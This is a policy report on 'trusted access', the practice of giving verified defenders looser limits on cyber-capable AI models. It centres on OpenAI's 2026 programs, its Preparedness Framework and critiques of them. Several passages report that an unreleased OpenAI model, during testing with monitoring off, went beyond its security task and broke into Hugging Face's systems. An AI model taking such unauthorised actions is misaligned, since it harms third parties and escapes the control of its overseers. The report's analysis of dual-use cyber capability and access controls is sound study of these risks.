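# Trusted access as a condition for releasing AI models with high cyber capability

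## What trusted access is and where it came from

Trusted access is a way of releasing an AI model that can do serious security work. The developer checks who some of its users are and what they want the model for, then gives them more cyber help than other users get. OpenAI has described this approach in the most detail, through its Trusted Access for Cyber program. Anthropic and Google restrict their strongest cyber models in their own ways. By June 2026, the leading laboratories were converging on "selective access" as a way to control these models and still sell them, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026).

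### One flaw, two uses

Suppose a web server asks each visitor for a name and reserves memory for 64 characters, but the programmer forgot to check the name's length. If a visitor sends 200 characters, the extra ones overwrite the neighbouring memory, which may hold the address of the instructions the program will run next. In that case, a visitor who picks the extra characters carefully can make the server run instructions the visitor chose.

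The missing check is a vulnerability, a flaw in software that someone can use to break its security. The carefully chosen input is an exploit, meaning working code or a method that takes advantage of the flaw. The vulnerability is a zero-day as long as the server's maintainers do not know about it, because they have had no days to fix it. The fix, a line of code that rejects any name over 64 characters, is a patch.

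Writing that line takes minutes, but getting it onto every affected machine takes far longer. *Beyond Glasswing* (Ee and Kraprayoon, 2026) points out that developers have to test a patch for conflicts because a bad one can break working systems, and that administrators have to test it again while keeping their own services running. In 2024 a faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike disrupted airports around the world. The exploit works on each machine until it has the patch. Trusted access is supposed to give defenders a head start, so that they learn of the flaw before any attacker does and can repair it in the interval.

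The difficulty is that defenders and attackers begin with the same work. A researcher hired to protect the server and a thief who wants its customer records both read the code, look for places where it accepts input without checking it, and work out what an overlong name would do. The researcher will often write the exploit too, because a working exploit proves that the flaw is real and shows how urgent the repair is. The researcher then reports the flaw, while the thief uses it to break in. OpenAI wrote in *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) that defensive and offensive work "often rely on the same underlying knowledge and techniques." Such capabilities are usually called dual-use.

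An AI developer therefore often can't tell from the text of a request whether it is legitimate. "Find the memory errors in this program and show me which ones I can exploit" could come from the program's maintainer or from a criminal, and a model that sees only the text must either help both or refuse both. To distinguish them, the developer would need to know who is asking and whether the software's owner has agreed. Some requests are easier to judge. Ee and Kraprayoon list tasks that favour defence, such as automated patching, keeping an inventory of an organisation's machines and sorting security alerts. At the other extreme, a request to steal data from a named company has no obvious innocent reading. The argument over access is mostly about finding vulnerabilities and writing exploits, which fall between these extremes.

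### What a developer can do with such a model

A developer can release the model to everyone on equal terms, withhold it, or release it with different limits for different users.

Equal release can mean publishing a model's weights or selling anyone access to a model that stays on the developer's servers. Once the weights are public, anyone can download them, and the developer cannot monitor or restrict how they are used. A developer that hosts the model can still watch for abuse and close accounts. Withholding the model keeps it from attackers, but also from people who would have used it to fix vulnerabilities, and it does not affect the models that other developers are building.

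Trusted access means releasing a model with different limits for different users. Users who have not been verified get the default restrictions: the model refuses some requests, and classifiers (automated monitors that flag or block risky activity) check the rest. OpenAI's system, as described in December 2025, may respond to a flag by blocking the answer, passing the request to a safer or less capable model, or referring the matter for enforcement, which combines automated and human review. A verified defender, a person or organisation that the developer has approved for authorised security work, gets looser limits or a more specialised model. Trusted access therefore depends on the developer being able to tell defenders from impostors, and on the default restrictions withstanding jailbreaks, which are inputs designed to get a model to give help that it should refuse.

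### Structured access

The idea of sorting users predates the AI models that made it urgent. When Toby Shevlane, at the University of Oxford, set out its general form in *Structured Access* (2022), AI developers worried about misuse were mostly debating which models, code and findings to publish. Shevlane argued that this question was too narrow. A trained model is a file that people can copy, but it is also a tool, and a developer can let people use the tool without giving them the file. He defined structured access as a controlled interaction between an AI system and its user, designed to prevent harmful use and to stop the user from getting around the limits by modifying or reproducing the system.

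Shevlane's case rests on dual use. Selective disclosure works well for plain facts, such as the number of warheads a country owns, because the discloser can reveal some and withhold others. But knowledge of how to do something has many applications, good and bad, and "there exists no sweet spot" at which the recipient can achieve only the good ones. He gives the example of DialoGPT, a Microsoft chatbot. Its builders worried about offensive output, so they published the model without the last piece of code needed to produce text. Users either got no text or found a substitute for the missing code online and had a complete, working system. Published information also spreads from one recipient to the next, and the publisher cannot call it back.

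A developer that runs the model on its own servers has more control over how it is used. It can vet users, set rules by purpose, cap the number of queries, watch for violations and withdraw a capability that turns out to be harmful. Shevlane's early example was GPT-3, which OpenAI at the time offered only to approved users through a web interface and a programming interface. The controls he listed included "tiered access for different types of actors," which is essentially trusted access under another name.

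Shevlane also raised the objection that this concentrates power among AI developers, who have a commercial interest in the outcome and may not be accountable to anyone. He replied that governments or independent bodies could set the standards for who gets what access, and he imagined a shared platform that would host models from many developers and have expert staff make those decisions. He also doubted that open release spreads power, because it lets each person use the technology but gives them no say over how others use it.

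The second reply is a good answer to people who think open release would solve the problem. It does not justify leaving the decision with companies, and Shevlane did not claim that it did. He argued that the developer's power spreads only when a wider system of governance takes over part of the decision. Developers have since adopted almost all of the technical half of his proposal, with hosted models, usage rules, monitoring and tiers. The institutional half has lagged, and in the 2026 cyber programs companies still choose who gets access.

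### Differential access

Structured access was a general scheme for preventing harm. In May 2025, *Asymmetry by Design*, a paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a research group, applied a similar idea to cybersecurity. It proposed "differential access," meaning that developers should shape access to AI cyber capabilities so that defenders gain an advantage over attackers. This involves blocking attackers and also getting the tools to defenders, which a company thinking only about misuse could easily neglect.

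IAPS distinguished options along a scale of risk:

- *Promote Access*, for lower-risk capabilities: open access and active encouragement, so that as many defenders as possible take them up.
- *Manage Access*, for medium-risk capabilities: controlled distribution, with some defenders given priority.
- *Deny by Default*, for higher-risk capabilities: access for a select group of defenders only.

The choice depends on the model's capabilities and on each defender's maturity and role. IAPS argued that developers should aim to give defenders an advantage even when they restrict access most tightly. The worry is that if defenders are denied a capability, some attackers will still get it, through theft or a rival's model, and the defenders will be unprepared.

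The proposal included four worked examples, two of which resemble programs that AI companies have since launched. One was a "rapid response force of keystone defenders," a small coalition between AI developers and the organisations whose software everyone else depends on. Another was an authorisation scheme that would give many vetted security researchers help with exploits, under monitoring. In April 2026 Anthropic began Project Glasswing, which gives its most cyber-capable model to a small group of organisations. Ee and Kraprayoon, who worked on the 2025 proposal, note that the partners included Apple, CrowdStrike and the Linux Foundation, all of which they had suggested as members of such a coalition. OpenAI's program is broader. According to IAPS's *Advancing America’s Cyber Strategy with Differential Access*, it admits vetted companies and independent security professionals, whereas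 Glasswing's launch partners were 12 major technology firms. These similarities don't prove that either company took the idea from IAPS, and most people would have suggested Apple and CrowdStrike.

The developers have mainly adopted the managing of access. Ee and Kraprayoon judge that neither company has a concrete plan for turning access into working defences at the places that need them most, such as hospitals, utilities and port authorities, which often lack the staff to use a powerful model even if they are given an account. The two have an interest in finding their own proposal only half-fulfilled, but the gap they describe is real, since an organisation with an approved account still needs people to install patches.

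### High and Critical

Neither proposal specified how capable a model must be before access to it should be restricted. OpenAI addresses this in its *Preparedness Framework*, first published in December 2023 and revised in April 2025, which ties safeguards to measured levels of dangerous capability. The framework covers biological and chemical capability, cybersecurity, and AI's ability to speed up AI research. It is concerned with "severe harm," which the 2025 version defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Much ordinary cybercrime falls below that threshold.

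Of the two levels, High means that a capability significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm, and Critical means that it opens a new route without ready precedent. For cybersecurity, OpenAI's post of December 2025 defined a High model as one that can either build working zero-day remote exploits, which operate over a network, against "well-defended systems," or "meaningfully assist" with elaborate, hard-to-detect break-ins at companies or industrial sites that are meant to cause real-world effects. OpenAI said it would plan as though each new model could reach this level. One reason was the speed of improvement on capture-the-flag challenges, contests in which the solver breaks into deliberately flawed systems. The score had risen from 27% for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November.

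The framework's own wording is slightly different. A model reaches High if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations, for instance by automating attacks on "reasonably hardened targets" from start to finish or by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities. A commentary on the revision, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, called that threshold vague and objected that models might greatly strengthen human attackers well before they automated anything. The December wording partly meets this objection because it requires only meaningful assistance, though what counts as meaningful remains a matter of judgement.

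The definition of Critical has stayed the same. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, gives two conditions, and a model needs to meet only one:

- It can find flaws and build working zero-day exploits for them, at every level of severity, in "many hardened real-world critical systems," with no human stepping in.
- It can "devise and execute end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" when a person supplies nothing more than a general goal.

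The level above High differs from it partly because it covers many systems and all severities, and partly because the model works without a person steering it. The same commentary described this level as extremely hard to reach. OpenAI nonetheless concluded that Astra, its newest flagship model, had reached it, and Astra is the first model the company has placed there.

The levels differ in when the safeguards must be ready. A High model needs them before OpenAI deploys it, along with security controls during development. A Critical model also needs safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it, because an outsider could steal a model that can break into hardened systems, or the model could take harmful actions that nobody asked for.

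The framework uses trusted access where OpenAI has to show that malicious users cannot cause severe harm with the model. For each plausible route to such harm, OpenAI must be able to claim at least one of three things: users cannot get the dangerous help out of the model, monitoring will stop them in time, or the people with access will not use it to cause that harm. OpenAI calls the last claim "Trust-based Access" and suggests supporting it with, for example, identity checks, existing customer relationships and gradual widening of the user group. The framework included this provision for verified users well before OpenAI had a cyber program that used it.

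OpenAI itself decides whether a model has reached a level. Staff test a version of the model that almost never refuses, so that refusals do not hide what it can do, and compile the results in a report. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company, reviews the report and judges whether the model has crossed a threshold. The group considers test scores but is not bound by them, and it can ask for deeper study first. It then assesses the safeguards and makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision on deployment and can also act without the group. The chief executive's office appoints the group's members. A committee of the board can review the decision, and the board can reverse it. Outsiders may test the model or give opinions when OpenAI sees a need, but they have no vote.

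How well this works depends on how accurately the company judges its own models, and in 2026 OpenAI misjudged at least one. During testing in July, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. According to Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, monitoring was not running on that model because the company had underestimated what it could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). Who does the assessing is also disputed. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, which OpenAI denies (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

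Astra was the first test of the Critical rules. In its 2025 framework, OpenAI had promised to halt further development of any Critical model until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard, and it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its stricter controls and let the rest continue. Eleven days later, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI was still promising to revise the framework. It is hard to say whether the partial pause kept the original promise, because the 2025 framework never specified what a Critical standard would be.

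By November, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use and from there to the public. The review's determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group. That is looser than the 2025 procedure, under which the group saw a report on every covered model, though the blog post may not describe the whole process.

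### Where the disagreement lies

A developer that wants defenders to have a model at one of these levels must decide how many of them should get it. OpenAI's approach is to verify defenders in large numbers and vary the help by tier. Another approach, closer to what Anthropic did with Glasswing, is to choose a few organisations that make very widely used software and limit the strongest models to them until the worst flaws are fixed. Others would open strong models to all customers and rely on monitoring to catch abuse. Jaya Baloo, an executive at the company Aisle, argues in Help Net Security's *Who pays when you gate cyber-capable AI models?* that limiting access can widen the gap between well-resourced organisations and everyone else.

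## OpenAI's argument for stricter defaults and verified access

OpenAI gave its reasons for trusted access piecemeal between December 2025 and October 2026, in product announcements, policy papers and an essay by its president. The five claims below are the company's own, but the numbering and order are this report's.

1. AI models are improving quickly at security work. In December 2025 OpenAI pointed to the jump in its models' capture-the-flag scores that autumn, and it expected later models to continue the trend.
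2. The same request can serve a repair or an attack. The example in OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), the February post that opened the program, is "find vulnerabilities in my code."
3. Refusals strict enough to stop attackers therefore also stop people doing honest work. In the same post OpenAI conceded that restrictions of this kind have "historically created friction for good-faith work."
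4. The risk of a request depends on more than the model. According to OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), a post of 14 April, it also depends on the user, on the "trust signals" around that user (evidence about whether to trust them) and on the level of access they have.
5. Other developers will soon offer models with similar skills. Some will be open-weight models, meaning that their weights are public. In February OpenAI gave this as its reason for getting its most capable models to defenders first.

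OpenAI concludes from these claims that it should tighten the limits on users it knows nothing about and loosen them for users it has verified.

The case for checking users gets stronger as models improve, because more capable models can do both more good and more harm. The forecast about rival models explains why OpenAI won't wait for better checks, but it doesn't show that checking users works.

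The claim about capability has held up well. Capture-the-flag contests use deliberately flawed systems, so high scores in 2025 proved little about real software. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reported that in April some security experts still thought many flaws found by AI were neither new nor easy to exploit. By November that view was harder to defend. OpenAI said its researchers had used GPT-6 Cyber, a model built to find and exploit flaws, to discover 81 previously unknown vulnerabilities in Firefox. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reported that Mozilla, the browser's maker, classified them as high severity.

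OpenAI added in April that safeguards cannot wait for one future threshold, because people were getting stronger results from existing models by combining them with better software and using more computing power on each task. A model that looked safe at release can therefore become more dangerous later without being changed.

### The same request at three levels of access

OpenAI's post *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (7 May 2026) illustrates the problem and the proposed solution with an example. A user asks for a proof of concept, with instructions, for a published flaw in React Server Components, part of a toolkit for building websites. A proof of concept is a small working exploit that demonstrates a flaw, and a defender might want one to check that a patch works.

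With default safeguards, GPT-5.5 either flagged the conversation or declined, and offered safer substitutes such as a tool that checks which version a server is running. With trusted access, the same model built a small vulnerable server, wrote an exploit for it and documented how to fix the flaw. OpenAI then made a riskier request, to run the exploit against a live server at a named address, which GPT-5.5 declined even with trusted access. GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI had opened to a smaller set of partners, wrote the code for the live attack and confirmed that it worked on a local test service.

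OpenAI picked these examples, so they show how the company wants the levels to behave but are little evidence of how reliably they do. They also show the limits of identity checks. An exploit run on the user's own test machine harms nobody, but one aimed at a live address is legitimate only if the server's owner has agreed, which an identity check cannot establish. OpenAI accepted this point in the same post, saying that before it widens access, it wants more confidence about who the user is, which systems they are targeting and whether the work has permission. Verifying users therefore addresses less of the risk than it seems to, since much of the risk lies in what a genuine person does with the model afterwards.

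Axios has also reported complaints about refusals. In April it reported that some of OpenAI's cyber partners had seen earlier GPT models refuse dual-use questions. By August many defenders were running into high refusal rates across the leading models, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). Neither report quantifies the problem, so it is hard to tell how much defensive work the refusals hindered.

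On 1 September OpenAI warned that its stricter safeguards on Astra would at first create more friction than it ultimately intended and might interrupt long tasks with no obvious connection to security. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported OpenAI's admission that the limits would delay some legitimate work by agencies and businesses to fix vulnerabilities.

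OpenAI argues for stricter defaults together with verified access, which is meant to relieve the burden those defaults place on honest users. The stricter the defaults, the more people depend on getting verified. A volunteer who maintains a small piece of open-source software and never applies faces the stricter defaults without that relief.

### Three principles

In its April post OpenAI named three principles behind the program: democratised access, iterative deployment and investment in ecosystem resilience.

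Democratised access means getting the tools to as many legitimate defenders as possible, large and small, while keeping out people who would misuse them. To avoid deciding arbitrarily who gets in, OpenAI said it would use "clear, objective criteria and methods." Its main example is the know-your-customer check, which banks run on new clients, and it planned to automate more of the process over time. It did not think it "practical or appropriate" to decide centrally who gets to defend themselves. Deciding centrally would be hard in a program that was then growing to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. It may also be inappropriate, because it is not clear what would entitle a software company to decide whose systems deserve protection. Fouad Matin, a cyber researcher at OpenAI, told reporters that nobody "should be in the business of picking winners and losers" in cybersecurity,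 Axios reported.

Iterative deployment means releasing a model carefully, watching what happens and updating the model and its safeguards. OpenAI favours this approach because it says it learns most from real use. That is plausible, but the method works best for mistakes that a developer can undo. If a model gives an attacker a working zero-day exploit, updating the model later does not take the exploit away. This is a good reason to start with a small group when a model is very permissive, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.4-Cyber, which it offered first to vetted security vendors, organisations and researchers.

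Ecosystem resilience covers what OpenAI does for defenders apart from loosening a model's limits. OpenAI has committed $10 million in credits for using its models, and it says it has reached more than 1,000 open-source projects with free security scanning. By its own count, Codex Security, its tool for finding and fixing flaws in code, has contributed to fixes for over 3,000 critical and high-severity vulnerabilities, though "contributed to" could mean several things. Still, this part of the program does the most for the volunteer who never applies for verified access. If OpenAI or a partner scans the volunteer's code and proposes a patch, the volunteer does not need a permissive model.

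For the strongest models, democratised access favours wide release, which conflicts with the small start that iterative deployment favours. OpenAI reconciles them by starting narrow and widening access later. That is sensible if there is plenty of time, but OpenAI bases its case for acting now on the claim that there isn't.

### Controlled acceleration

Later in April, OpenAI set out its policy argument in *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* (2026), a nine-page action plan with a foreword by Sasha Baker, the company's head of national security policy. OpenAI rejects both unrestricted release and confining frontier cyber capabilities to a few chosen organisations. It proposes "controlled acceleration," which means getting advanced capabilities to trusted defenders quickly while keeping the safeguards, monitoring and means of intervention that prevent misuse.

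Most of OpenAI's argument is against limiting access to a small circle of partners. The company argues that existing models are already useful for many kinds of cyber work, that criminal groups will adopt whatever tools they can get, and that attackers will not wait while a handful of partners prepares. Defence also depends on many organisations with their own systems to protect. The plan lists government agencies, banks, cloud platforms, software suppliers, infrastructure operators and state and local authorities. A few expert partners can fix widely used software at its source, but they can't install the fix or correct server settings in every town hall.

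Under "controlled acceleration", OpenAI asks for stronger vetting, firmer security commitments, closer monitoring and a clearer account of what the user will do with a model as that model becomes more powerful or more permissive. The company also wants to be able to reverse a decision if risk rises, by cutting a user's quota, asking for fresh proof of identity, moving the user to a lower tier or withdrawing access altogether. *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026), an OpenAI post from earlier that month, argues that defenders should get these capabilities broadly, but that "access should scale with trust, validation, and safeguards."

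*OpenAI wants to put its most powerful model at all levels* (Gold, 2026), a CNN report, contrasted OpenAI's approach with Anthropic's. Anthropic argued that a slower and more cautious rollout was needed to slow the arms race that AI has set off among hackers. Baker told CNN that cyber defence should not be reserved for "the Fortune 50" or the companies that can afford to pay. OpenAI also sells access to its models, so the policy it presents as fairer is also the one with more customers. That does not make the argument wrong, but it is a reason to look at its weaker points.

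OpenAI's plan says that criminals do not need the most advanced models, because mid-tier systems already help them with phishing, reconnaissance and malware. If so, limits on the strongest models will do little about ordinary cybercrime. The best case for verified access concerns the rarer, severe attacks that the Preparedness Framework covers. The plan discusses both threats without saying which one verified access is meant to stop. Its description of ordinary crime supports giving defenders better tools, but not keeping those tools from everyone else.

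The plan also has trouble reaching the hospitals, utilities and other small operators that lack the staff to run a frontier model. OpenAI proposed to reach them through intermediaries, such as companies that manage security for many clients, security vendors and programs supported by CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency. TechInformed's *OpenAI expands cyber AI access for vetted defenders* observed that this moves some of the oversight risk onto the intermediaries. It cited a 2026 report from the security firm Guardz, in which abuse of remote-management software accounted for 26% of detections. Service providers use this software to look after clients' machines remotely, and attackers like it because it gives them the same access. A provider that serves a hundred hospitals can deploy a defence to all of them efficiently, but an intruder who compromised the provider could also reach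 them all.

OpenAI wrote that "access alone is not enough" and asked for faster sharing of intelligence between government and industry, a common view of the threat, and a government-led coordination hub. Its argument for trusted access therefore relies partly on institutions that it cannot build itself.

### The Defender's Window

The fullest statement of why defenders must hurry is *The Defender's Window*, which OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published in mid-August 2026, after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July. Brockman told companies that they had limited time to find their own flaws before attackers with similar tools did. OpenAI reused the title for a live keynote on 3 September.

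Brockman argued that every company has accumulated weaknesses, including old bugs, forgotten permissions and leaked passwords, which attackers once needed skill and patience to find and combine. In the Hugging Face incident, a group of AI agents did this without human direction, and he took that as a preview of what typical attackers would soon be able to do. He wrote that since earlier in the year OpenAI had released its cyber capabilities only to trusted defenders, to give them an advantage. Open-weight models had meanwhile come within "only a few months" of the frontier. He expected another open-weight model at the end of August to speed up the threat. He linked to that model without naming it, and according to The Next Web's *Greg Brockman says OpenAI underestimated its own models' cyber skills*, the link led to GLM-5.3, from the Chinese lab Zhipu.

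Brockman described how a temporary lead could produce lasting security gains. Patching removes old flaws one at a time. OpenAI is also training models to write code with far fewer flaws, and it hopes to use their mathematical skill for formal verification, which means proving that a program has its intended security properties. Even an excellent flaw-finding model would give an attacker little advantage against software that has no flaws of the relevant kind. This is the best reason in OpenAI's writings to expect that AI will eventually favour defence. However, Brockman presented it as a prospect, and secure new code does not repair the old code that hospitals and utilities still run.

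His practical advice supports the case for trusted access less strongly. He described asking an OpenAI agent to check his personal website. It found 13 issues in about 15 minutes, including settings that would have let a stranger forge email from him, and fixed them over the next hour. The agent used the version of GPT-5.6 Sol available to any customer without special approval. Only one of his ten recommendations to companies, on preparing to investigate a break-in, includes applying for trusted access, and he added that rivals' products would also work.

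A personal website is an easy test, and checking one's own settings is very different from writing exploits. But if ordinary access is enough for most of what Brockman wants companies to do this year, strict defaults hinder defenders less than the complaints about refusals suggest, and most defenders need verified access less than OpenAI's program implies. The permissive models matter mainly to specialists who test whether a flaw can actually be exploited.

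Brockman and OpenAI's chief scientist both admitted that the company had underestimated its models. That weakens the action plan's sliding scale, because OpenAI can match its vetting to a model's power only if it knows how powerful the model is.

### How long the gate can last

If rival models will soon have the same skills without access restrictions, OpenAI's restrictions will protect people only until those models arrive. In the action plan, OpenAI described its present lead as temporary and wrote that advanced cyber-capable AI would "almost certainly" become available worldwide. In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, a blueprint of October 2026, it called the advantage "potentially temporary." In a September interview summarised in Exame's *Precisamos levar os riscos a sério* (2026), Brockman said that many models able to break into a company's live systems would exist "perhaps"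 within six months.

Suppose, for example, that an equally capable open-weight model appears six months after OpenAI's. A bank that gets access at once and needs three months to find and patch its worst flaws finishes three months before attackers can use the open-weight model. A hospital group that waits two months for approval, then needs five to test patches on equipment it can't switch off, finishes a month after they can. Waiting for approval shortens a defender's head start, and this does the most harm to organisations that patch slowly.

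OpenAI's caution also uses up time that defenders could spend preparing. In September, OpenAI gave advanced cyber work with Astra first to a small group of testers, with wider access for defenders to follow. In November, CNA reported, it released GPT-6 Cyber to select customers and promised it to other approved organisations over the following weeks. Each delay is a reasonable precaution against misuse, but the action plan's premise that attackers will not wait counts against it.

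OpenAI could also widen access to each model as rivals catch up with it, and keep the strict limits for the next one. It did something similar in November, when it made its earlier GPT-5.6 Cyber available to all organisations in its top tier on the day that GPT-6 Cyber appeared. But in May OpenAI gave a different reason, saying it expected access to broaden because verification and monitoring would improve. Tying access to those improvements lets OpenAI set the timetable, whereas widening it once attackers can get equal help elsewhere would make the timetable depend on Zhipu and other developers of open-weight models.

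Some researchers think the second condition already holds for part of the program. They say the lower tier's limits put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models with the guardrails removed, a complaint that The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026) relayed from TechCrunch. The researchers have an interest in looser limits, but their complaint follows from OpenAI's own forecast. Limits on a hosted model would still do some good after an equally capable open model arrived, because attackers would have to set up and run their own system, and OpenAI could still spot and report those who tried its service. That is a much smaller benefit than keeping the capability out of attackers' hands.

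The forecast that dangerous rivals will arrive soon can justify building stronger models faster, as well as delivering them quickly to defenders. Pachocki, the chief scientist, called the need for defensive systems the strongest argument he saw for continuing to train much smarter models quickly, in a passage that Willison (2026) reproduced. He added that the need must not become "an excuse for recklessness." His warning is apt because OpenAI treats rising capability as something it must respond to, although it is one of the companies causing the rise. In its action plan, OpenAI observed that techniques spread and competitors adapt. If that is right, each stronger model it trains may help attackers get a similar one sooner.

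### What checking users leaves out

In December 2025, before the trusted access program existed, OpenAI wrote that it could not rely on any single kind of safeguard, and it gave "vetted access alone" as an example. It also accepted that no system could guarantee complete prevention of misuse without badly hurting defensive work. OpenAI therefore makes a modest claim for trusted access, that it reduces the harm strict limits do to defenders while other safeguards handle much of the misuse.

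In April OpenAI judged those other safeguards good enough for the broad release of its current models, and expected versions of them to suffice for the more powerful models coming next. Over the long term it expected to need "more expansive defenses," because future models would soon surpass even the best purpose-built cyber models of the day. Less than five months later OpenAI placed Astra at the Critical level, and the model needed stronger protections. One addition was a more cautious setting that makes Astra refuse a wider range of requests from accounts that look risky, so information about users can tighten the limits as well as loosen them.

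The Hugging Face incident exposed a larger gap in OpenAI's argument, because the claims about ambiguous requests, refusals and user risk all concern a person who asks a model for help. Nobody asked OpenAI's models to attack Hugging Face. They went beyond a security test they were working on with reduced safeguards, so checking customers' identities would have made no difference. In September OpenAI listed two routes to severe harm from a model like Astra, malicious users and the model's own unauthorised actions, and verification addresses only the first. In the October blueprint OpenAI asked governments to require model developers, hosting services, companies that build on the models and users to secure the systems they control. These measures would still be useful after equally capable models became available without verification.

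### "Objective criteria" and the top tier

OpenAI's promise of objective criteria is easiest to keep at the program's lowest level of access. In February, the company began with an identity check for individuals, which treats a student and a senior engineer alike. But in the same post, it described access to its more permissive models as "invite-only."

OpenAI kept this distinction in August, when it reorganised the program, by then called Daybreak, into two tiers. Daybreak Blue loosens the safeguards on general models for defensive work, and Daybreak Red gives approved organisations specialised cyber models. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* presents both as ways to reach trusted defenders "everywhere" before attackers use offensive AI at scale.

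OpenAI loosened its safeguards on the most sensitive work almost entirely in Red. In an internal test, it gave its models requests it considers higher-risk, which were to chain exploits together, get around a login or gain higher privileges on a machine. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them with its standard safeguards and 2% through Blue, while GPT-5.6-Cyber, in Red, completed 95%, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI expands Daybreak with GPT-5.6-Cyber amid AI cyber breaches*. Blue may help much more with the tasks it is meant for, such as reviewing code and checking patches, but it gives almost no help to a defender who needs to prove that a serious flaw is exploitable.

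OpenAI says on its help pages that approval for Daybreak is not automatic and that it weighs identity and trust, risk, the intended use and the applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem." Red needs a separate approval, according to OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*, and GPT-6 Cyber has a further requirement on top of that.

For an applicant, a criterion is objective if two reviewers with the same file would reach the same decision and the applicant could roughly predict it. Proof of identity meets that standard, but the ability to strengthen the ecosystem does not, at least until OpenAI explains how it measures that ability. That criterion also favours large companies, since one with millions of customers will nearly always look more useful than a researcher working alone. In the action plan, OpenAI said it would give priority to firms whose defensive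 work protects thousands or millions of others. That is a reasonable way to use a short head start, but it ranks defenders by importance, which is hard to reconcile with Matin's remark about winners and losers.

OpenAI has good reasons to use its own judgment in approving customers at this level. One wrongly approved customer could do great damage with a model that completes nearly every exploit request, and an impostor could use a published checklist to prepare. OpenAI could say that it selects the members of its top tier and explain how. Instead, Baker said that the company did not believe it should be the "sole determinants" of who gets its tools, and told Gold that it would take some guidance from the White House. Two weeks earlier, Axios had reported that OpenAI was not yet offering GPT-5.4-Cyber to US government agencies and would evaluate their access through its own internal reviews.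 OpenAI still makes the final decision, though outside advice may influence it.

The April post presented automated, objective checks as a long-term goal, and the top tier may eventually use them. But OpenAI keeps adding stronger models at the top and opening each one to a chosen group first. Defenders outside that group have to wait during the first weeks after a release, when the head start is longest.

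## How OpenAI applied the condition, from GPT-5.3-Codex to GPT-6 Cyber

OpenAI applied trusted access in six releases between February and November 2026. As its models got better at security work, it tightened the default restrictions and gave verified defenders looser limits or separate models. The levels in the table are OpenAI's own ratings under its Preparedness Framework.

| Date (2026) | Model | Level | What ordinary users got | What verified users got |
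|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 February | GPT-5.3-Codex | Treated as High | The model, with cyber safety training and added safeguards | Fewer blocks after an identity check; more permissive models for a few organisations |
| 14 April | GPT-5.4-Cyber | High (rating of GPT-5.4) | GPT-5.4 with default restrictions | Fewer blocks on existing models; GPT-5.4-Cyber for the highest tiers |
| 7 May | GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.5-Cyber | High | GPT-5.5 with default restrictions | GPT-5.5 with fewer blocks; GPT-5.5-Cyber in a limited preview |
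| 10 August | GPT-5.6-Cyber | High | GPT-5.6 Sol with default restrictions | Daybreak Blue: GPT-5.6 Sol without its cyber classifiers. Daybreak Red: GPT-5.6-Cyber |
| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra | Critical | Astra with stricter refusals and more monitoring | Advanced cyber work for a small group of testers, with Daybreak Blue to follow |
| 5 November | GPT-6 Cyber | Critical | No access | Selected Daybreak Red customers first, the rest of Red over the following weeks |

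OpenAI began the program as Trusted Access for Cyber and later ran it as Daybreak. The date of that change is the least certain in the chronology. *OpenAI Expands Daybreak Cybersecurity Tools with GPT-5.5-Cyber* (Morano, 2026) gives 12 May, which OpenAI's posts fit but don't confirm. On 7 May OpenAI still wrote only of Trusted Access for Cyber, and on 22 June its post *Daybreak* (2026) announced an expansion of a program already running. In August, about three months after Daybreak began, OpenAI reorganised it into the Blue and Red tiers.

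### An identity check, then a separate model

GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, was the first model OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber alongside it (TestingCatalog, *OpenAI expands Trusted Access for GPT-5.4 Cyber*, 2026). Starting with GPT-5.2, OpenAI had trained its models to handle cyber requests safely, and it added more safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex and again for GPT-5.4.

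An individual who kept running into these safeguards could verify their identity. The user submitted a photo of a government-issued ID, which an outside company, Persona, processed, and got "reduced friction" on security tasks in return (Willison, 2026). The check puts a real name on the account, which should deter some criminals, but it can't show whether the person works in security. It makes sense that OpenAI relaxed the safeguards only a little for these users and kept its more permissive models for a few organisations.

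On 14 April, OpenAI released GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 trained further to refuse less security work. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.4-Cyber model for vetted security pros* (2026) highlighted one addition, binary reverse engineering, which means working out what a finished program does without seeing its source code. Defenders need this to study malware because they don't have its source code. Attackers can use the same skill to look for flaws in commercial software whose code is private. OpenAI offered the model only to customers in its highest tiers, and others in the program could ask for a higher tier by giving more proof that they were defenders.

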